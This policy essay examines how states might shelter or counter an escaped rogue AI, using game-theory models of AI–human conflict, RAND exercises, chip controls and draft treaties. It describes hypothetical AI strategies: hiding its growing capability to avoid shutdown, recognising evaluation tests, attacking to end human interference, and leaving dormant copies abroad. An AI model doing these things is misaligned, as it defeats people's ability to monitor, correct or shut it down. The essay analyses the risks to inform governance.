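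Even a sincere promise may not survive a change in the balance of power. In their draft, Salib and Goldstein describe two sides competing for a fixed stock of resources. A fight would destroy 20% of the stock, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, less than the 50% it would get from an equal split.

If the AI improves until its chance of winning is 80%, it can expect 64% from a fight (80% of the 80% left after fighting), so an equal split is no longer enough to keep the peace. The host could offer more, but if it expects the AI to become this strong, it has a reason to shut the AI down while it still can. The draft calls this a "Thucydides Trap". The AI therefore has a reason to hide how capable it is becoming, which would make its promises even harder to trust.

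### Where an AI may be easier to hold than a hacker

A government that runs the data center can record the AI's connections and read what it writes as it works. Salib and Goldstein suggest duties the law could attach to AI rights, such as logging what the AI uses its compute for, accepting monitoring and handing over copies of its weights. A host state could demand the same in return for shelter.

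With a copy of the weights, officials could also put the AI through thousands of mock attacks to see whether it spared domestic targets, which they can't do with a hacker. But the results would be less useful if the AI recognized the tests. A state with the weights would also have less need of the original AI.

The AI might also value a long relationship. A rich hacker can retire, but an AI that wants to keep running needs a steady supply of chips and power, and most governments would probably try to shut it down. The host may lose interest first, because if open-weight models catch up within a year, it could replace the AI with a free one.

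### Why both sides might attack first

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to explain why people and an AI might fight even if both would be better off at peace. Their AI has roughly human-level abilities and goals that partly conflict with people's. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently ending people's power to interfere. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

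| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

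A promise not to delete the AI would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose people make the AI work for them but guarantee its survival. The AI obeys only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they get more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, people can keep 3,500 and give the AI 1,500. But if it were worth 3,999, there would be too little to satisfy both.

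### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the article's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack, and they can keep trading.

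The bargain holds only if neither side knows which trade will be the last. If they knew, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would have a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first.

The 1,667 figure ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, for example because the relationship might end before they arrive. Discounting limits what all future trades are worth together, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If there is a 1% chance after each trade that the relationship ends, the whole series has an expected value of only 300 (3 divided by 0.01). For the series to be worth more than 5,000, that chance has to be below 0.06%. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, but a host government that might change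 its mind at any time could easily exceed it.

Research on countries gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. A 1999 review cited in the article found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But these findings may not apply to an AI, which, unlike a country, might be able to move abroad quickly.

### A secret deal has no court

Salib and Goldstein write about legal rights in general, not secret deals with one government, so applying their model to a sheltered AI is an inference. The main difference is that no neutral party could enforce the deal. An AI could hardly sue a government for breaking a promise that the government denied making. Salib and Goldstein point out that traders are better off in a jurisdiction that enforces contracts vigorously. An AI with a choice would therefore have reason to avoid the countries most likely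 to shelter it, but AIs have no such choice yet because the law almost everywhere treats them as objects.

Without a court, each side would have to keep its word for the sake of future business. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, accepts that informal rules work well in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but argues that reputation is not enough in a large economy, which needs law. A government and an AI that deal with each other every day are more like a small community.

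Whether such a deal lasts depends on how easily either side can leave. The article's example of a trade without a contract is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does, while a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5.

Suppose, in that example, that a partner who has been cheated never cooperates again, and call the chance of another round *q*. Keeping the deal is worth 3 / (1 − *q*) in total. Cheating brings 5 now and then *v* in each later round, where *v* is what the cheater can earn without that partner's cooperation. Keeping the deal is worth at least as much as cheating if *q* is at least 2 / (5 − *v*).

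| Cheater's later earnings per round (*v*) | Chance of another round needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 (no other partner) | 50% |
| 2 (a worse partner) | 67% |
| 3 (an equally good partner) | 100% |

An AI that could move to an equally good host would gain by cheating its first one unless the relationship was certain to continue forever. Copies abroad raise what the AI can earn after cheating, and a shortage of chips lowers it. The state has the same incentive to cheat if it can replace the AI by seizing the weights and running the model itself.

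### What if the AI outgrows the deal?

*Beyond Control*, an online essay, defends replacing control of AIs with contracts. One reply objects that an AI that created prosperity would soon outgrow humanity and could then ignore it. If so, trade would only postpone the conflict.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would use up scarce chips.

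Whether a host state could hold an AI to the bargain depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to survive, so an AI that lacked chips could trade other things for them. But people do need energy, and in the draft, Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy might do better by taking the power supply for itself. They also concede that trade could help an AI become so strong that it no longer had a reason to cooperate. Their proposed safeguards include a ban on the AI improving itself without human oversight and, as a last resort, a system that could cripple world production of advanced AI chips.

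A single host state has less leverage over an AI than humanity as a whole does. The AI would no longer need its deal with the state once it could get chips and protection elsewhere, long before it could do without people altogether. Few governments could threaten the world's chip production.

### When the host needs the AI

The dependence could also reverse, with the state coming to rely on the AI. A government might start by having the AI search stolen files. If that went well, it might let the AI defend government networks, or come to rely on the AI's income for foreign currency. The staff who used to do this work might leave or lose their skills. Cutting the AI's power would then hurt the state too, perhaps more than it would hurt an AI with copies abroad. The AI could ask for more chips or fewer network restrictions, and officials would find it hard to refuse.

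No government is documented as having depended on a rogue AI in this way, and the hacker cases offer no close parallel. North Korea relies heavily on its hackers' income, but it commands those hackers and can train new ones. Russia has jailed hackers and money launderers without visible harm to itself. A host could reduce the risk by keeping people or a second model ready to take over the AI's work, but that would cost money, and the government might not see the need until it tried to switch the AI off.

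## Pressure on a government that shelters an AI

Other governments could put pressure on a government that relied on a rogue AI. They could accuse it publicly, cut off its supplies, negotiate in private, hold it to a treaty or sabotage its data centers. In the hacker cases, outside pressure damaged gangs far more often than it changed a host state's policy. Some kinds of pressure might work better with an AI, mainly because a large model needs chips that outsiders can trace and withhold.

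### Naming the AI and its host

Naming hackers hurt them because they could no longer travel safely and their colleagues began to see them as a risk. An AI doesn't need to travel, and nobody knows whether being named would affect it. But an accusation can also include useful technical details, as the FBI's did after the Bybit theft. A notice about a rogue AI could list its cryptocurrency wallets and rented accounts so that companies could refuse to deal with it.

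A public accusation also makes it harder for the host to claim ignorance. In the hacker cases, accusations alone rarely led the host to act. China apparently did nothing about the money trader after foreign governments sent it the trader's details. An accusation could even make a host less willing to give up the AI, since its officials would seem to be obeying a foreign power.

### RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents

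Before governments can accuse a host, they need to know what attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts coped in an exercise when they didn't know. RAND, an American research institute, ran the two-hour exercise with four groups over two months from spring 2025. The participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen of the 50 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one.

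The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The groups had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

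The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

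Some of these responses are incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it to help lock down networks. Participants therefore wanted faster ways to find out who was behind an attack. All four groups also thought it would help to set up a private channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis. They identified some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

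The exercise shows what American officials might argue about, but not how another government would react, because nobody played China or any other host state. Halfway through, the organizers also told the groups who was responsible, whereas officials in a real crisis might have to decide before they knew.

### How a denial would help the host

A host state could delay a response just by keeping several explanations plausible. Suppose an AI is attacking American companies from a data center in China. Beijing could say it was a runaway American model and offer to help catch it, and Washington would find it awkward to impose sanctions while accepting the help. Or Beijing could blame criminals, and investigators would have to rule that out. Meanwhile, the AI could keep earning money or copy itself to other countries. An innocent government might say the same things, so outsiders would learn little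 from the denial.

The protection rule roughly shows how much this could matter. With a 0.8 chance of blame, the invented poor state with cheap electricity had 6 points for protecting the AI and 7 for stopping it, assuming the state could not seize the model. If denials cut the chance of blame to 0.5, the points for stopping the AI would fall to 5.5 and the state would keep it running. The scores are guesses, but a lower chance of blame would make protection more attractive whatever the exact numbers.

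Other governments can avoid part of the problem by asking the host to act rather than confess. They could give the host the servers' address and ask it to disconnect them and preserve the records, regardless of who was behind the attack. This fits the duty of due diligence, which does not depend on who caused the harm. A host that was also a victim would have good reason to agree. A refusal would suggest that the host was sheltering the AI, though it might be hiding something else in the same building.

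### Withholding chips

Bulletproof hosts such as Aeza survived sanctions partly by transferring their internet addresses to a new company. Chips are much harder to replace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international ban on building superintelligence. Governments with authority over the chip companies can limit the chip supply of a state that shelters an AI.

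Export controls would not disable the chips a host already has, and China has far more than it would need to run one large model. The controls would hurt China's AI industry as a whole long before they stopped one runaway copy. They would work better against a small country whose only large data center depended on foreign chips and customers.

Pressure on the owner of the data center hosting the AI may work even if the government doesn't change its mind. RUSI's participants found that companies serving hackers are more exposed to sanctions than intelligence officers are. A commercial data center with foreign customers has even more to lose. Its owner could close the AI's account, unless the government ordered the owner to keep it open.

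Sanctions on suppliers also depend on knowing where the chips go. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for governments to share more information about compute. Tracking is most useful if it starts before an AI escapes. It would be of little use against a model small enough to run on two chips and of no use against one running on TV boxes.

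### Quiet requests

Private diplomacy has persuaded a few host states to act. Russia arrested members of REvil, and Cambodia refused to renew a payment company's license. Neither government gave up much, and a state that had already copied a rogue AI's weights might also lose little by shutting down the original.

Diplomacy may be too slow, though. Seven months passed between the Geneva summit and the REvil arrests, but an AI might copy itself to other countries within hours. Officials could also lose time deciding whether they faced an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

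### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China took a step toward faster warnings in September 2026. In nearly identical announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

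Two days before the talks that produced the agreement, CNN published a story about a near miss, which Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts. In spring 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Neither government has connected CNN's story to the talks. The chatbot made a mistake while working for its users, which is a very different problem from a runaway copy.

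Huxiu adds that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, or when a government must report one. They also kept American chip export controls out of the talks. By November 12 they were still developing the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models.

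If that remains the rule, Washington would be expected to warn Beijing about an escaped American model, even one running in China, though neither announcement covers what Beijing should then do. The two governments have promised to talk and to set up the channel, but not to look for rogue AIs on their own soil, report any they find, or shut them down.

A working channel would still have some value, because it would make it harder for a government to claim, as the Kremlin did in 2021, that it had received no requests. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, which is close to what RAND's participants asked for.

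### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to make a broader agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

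So far this is only a proposal, and it does not oblige any government, including Britain's, to act against an AI on its territory. The part about disclosing incidents could be useful if it required governments to report unauthorized copies running in their countries, whoever had built the model. A general promise of human control would add little to what China already says.

### MIRI's draft agreement

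A treaty could turn a request into a legal duty, but the hacker cases show how easily states neglect such duties. China and Russia kept hosting North Korean workers despite the UN resolution, and Russia's veto later ended the monitoring.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft for MIRI, proposes much stricter checks. It would stop development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers could build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Members would also have to move any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100 equivalents into a monitored facility.

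A host could probably shelter some rogue AIs without breaking these rules. The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade trials needed two chips. At that rate, sixteen chips could run a model with nearly a trillion parameters. A 5-trillion-parameter model would have to run in a monitored facility, but inspectors there would be looking for forbidden training and research, and a rogue AI that was only earning money might look like an ordinary program. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controlling the use of existing dangerous models would take more invasive measures. The host would clearly be breaking the agreement if it let the AI train a more powerful successor.

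Under the draft, a member suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's executive council calls for an inspection, the member must grant access within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. The other could still use its spies and satellites.

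Countries that refuse to join would face controls on chip exports. Given credible evidence that a country was trying to develop superintelligence, members could respond with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack the facilities. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate, but a target that had never joined would have made no such promise.

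The most obvious objection is that no government seems ready to sign. Scher and colleagues accept this, but reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that countries could start with smaller steps. MIRI lists secure communication channels between senior officials as one such step. The US–China channel is a modest version of this, but falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centers.

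Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give authoritarian governments new powers. Scher and colleagues answer that a company or government that controlled superintelligence would have far more power, and that safeguards could limit how officials use the monitoring.

A country could also keep its chips and then break the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that destroying existing chips would slow this down, but they chose to let people keep using AI. They are optimistic that close verification and political will would be enough, though that is harder to believe of a nuclear-armed state already under heavy sanctions.

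### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that states will break treaties "without the threat of force". MIRI's draft partly answers this objection, since it allows force. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modeled on nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to dominate others through AI, or risks losing control of it, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on the developer, then secretly degrade its training runs or make its chips fail. They could later escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, and then to physical strikes.

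Foreign police have sabotaged REvil and LockBit without Russia's consent. Neither operation changed Russia's general policy. Attacking a gang's servers is also much less provocative than damaging a data center that matters to the state.

Deterrence should work best on a government that shelters an AI for the money. The rent from one copy of the AI would be tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, and few governments would risk losing one for it. A threat to attack the data center is less convincing if the host has nuclear weapons, because carrying it out could start a war.

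MAIM was also designed for training projects, which saboteurs can set back by ruining the work in progress, but a finished AI with a copy abroad could start again there. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that deterrence works poorly if "rogue regimes" obtain large numbers of chips, and proposes preventing this by fighting smuggling. That would not help against a regime that already had enough chips to run an AI.

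Sabotage might escalate by accident. To reduce that risk, the paper suggests that rivals make clear in advance which actions they would take, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. Inspections would be hard to apply to a rogue AI, which could rent chips in the same building as lawful customers. An attack on the building would then cut off those customers too.

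### Three global countermeasures

Damaging one data center would not be enough to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do quickly and on its own in such a case. It assumes that the AI threatens both human well-being on a huge scale and the survival of the American government.

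| Option | How it would work | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids | Widespread damage and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Operators stop routing traffic, disable the system that looks up internet addresses, or disconnect cables | Disruption of hospitals, banks and other essential services |
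| AI against AI | Programs use up the rogue AI's computing power or hunt down and delete its copies | The new programs could also escape human control |

The first option, using nuclear detonations to create electromagnetic pulses, would require many weapons. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to produce strong pulses over a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding could reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

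Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not stop the AI. Twelve organizations run the main servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are based in the United States. Switching these servers off would inconvenience people more than it would an AI that already knew the addresses. Most of the companies that carry the internet's main traffic are abroad, so Washington could not simply order them to stop. Physically disconnecting everything would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in operation or planned.

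Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control. The study concludes that none of the three options can be relied on, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and planning with partners before a crisis.

These options do not require the host state's permission, but they would also damage other countries. Vermeer does not assess local measures such as cutting power to a data center, but notes that authorities might prefer them to a nuclear pulse if they could identify the target. A host state can cut the power with far less harm to anyone else, so the worse the alternatives are, the more it can ask for in return for its help.

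A government that paid for this help would need to make sure the AI stayed off. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the emergency measures ended. If it had spread across borders, stopping it would take either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The host could switch off the servers it knew about but could not guarantee that no copies remained in other countries.
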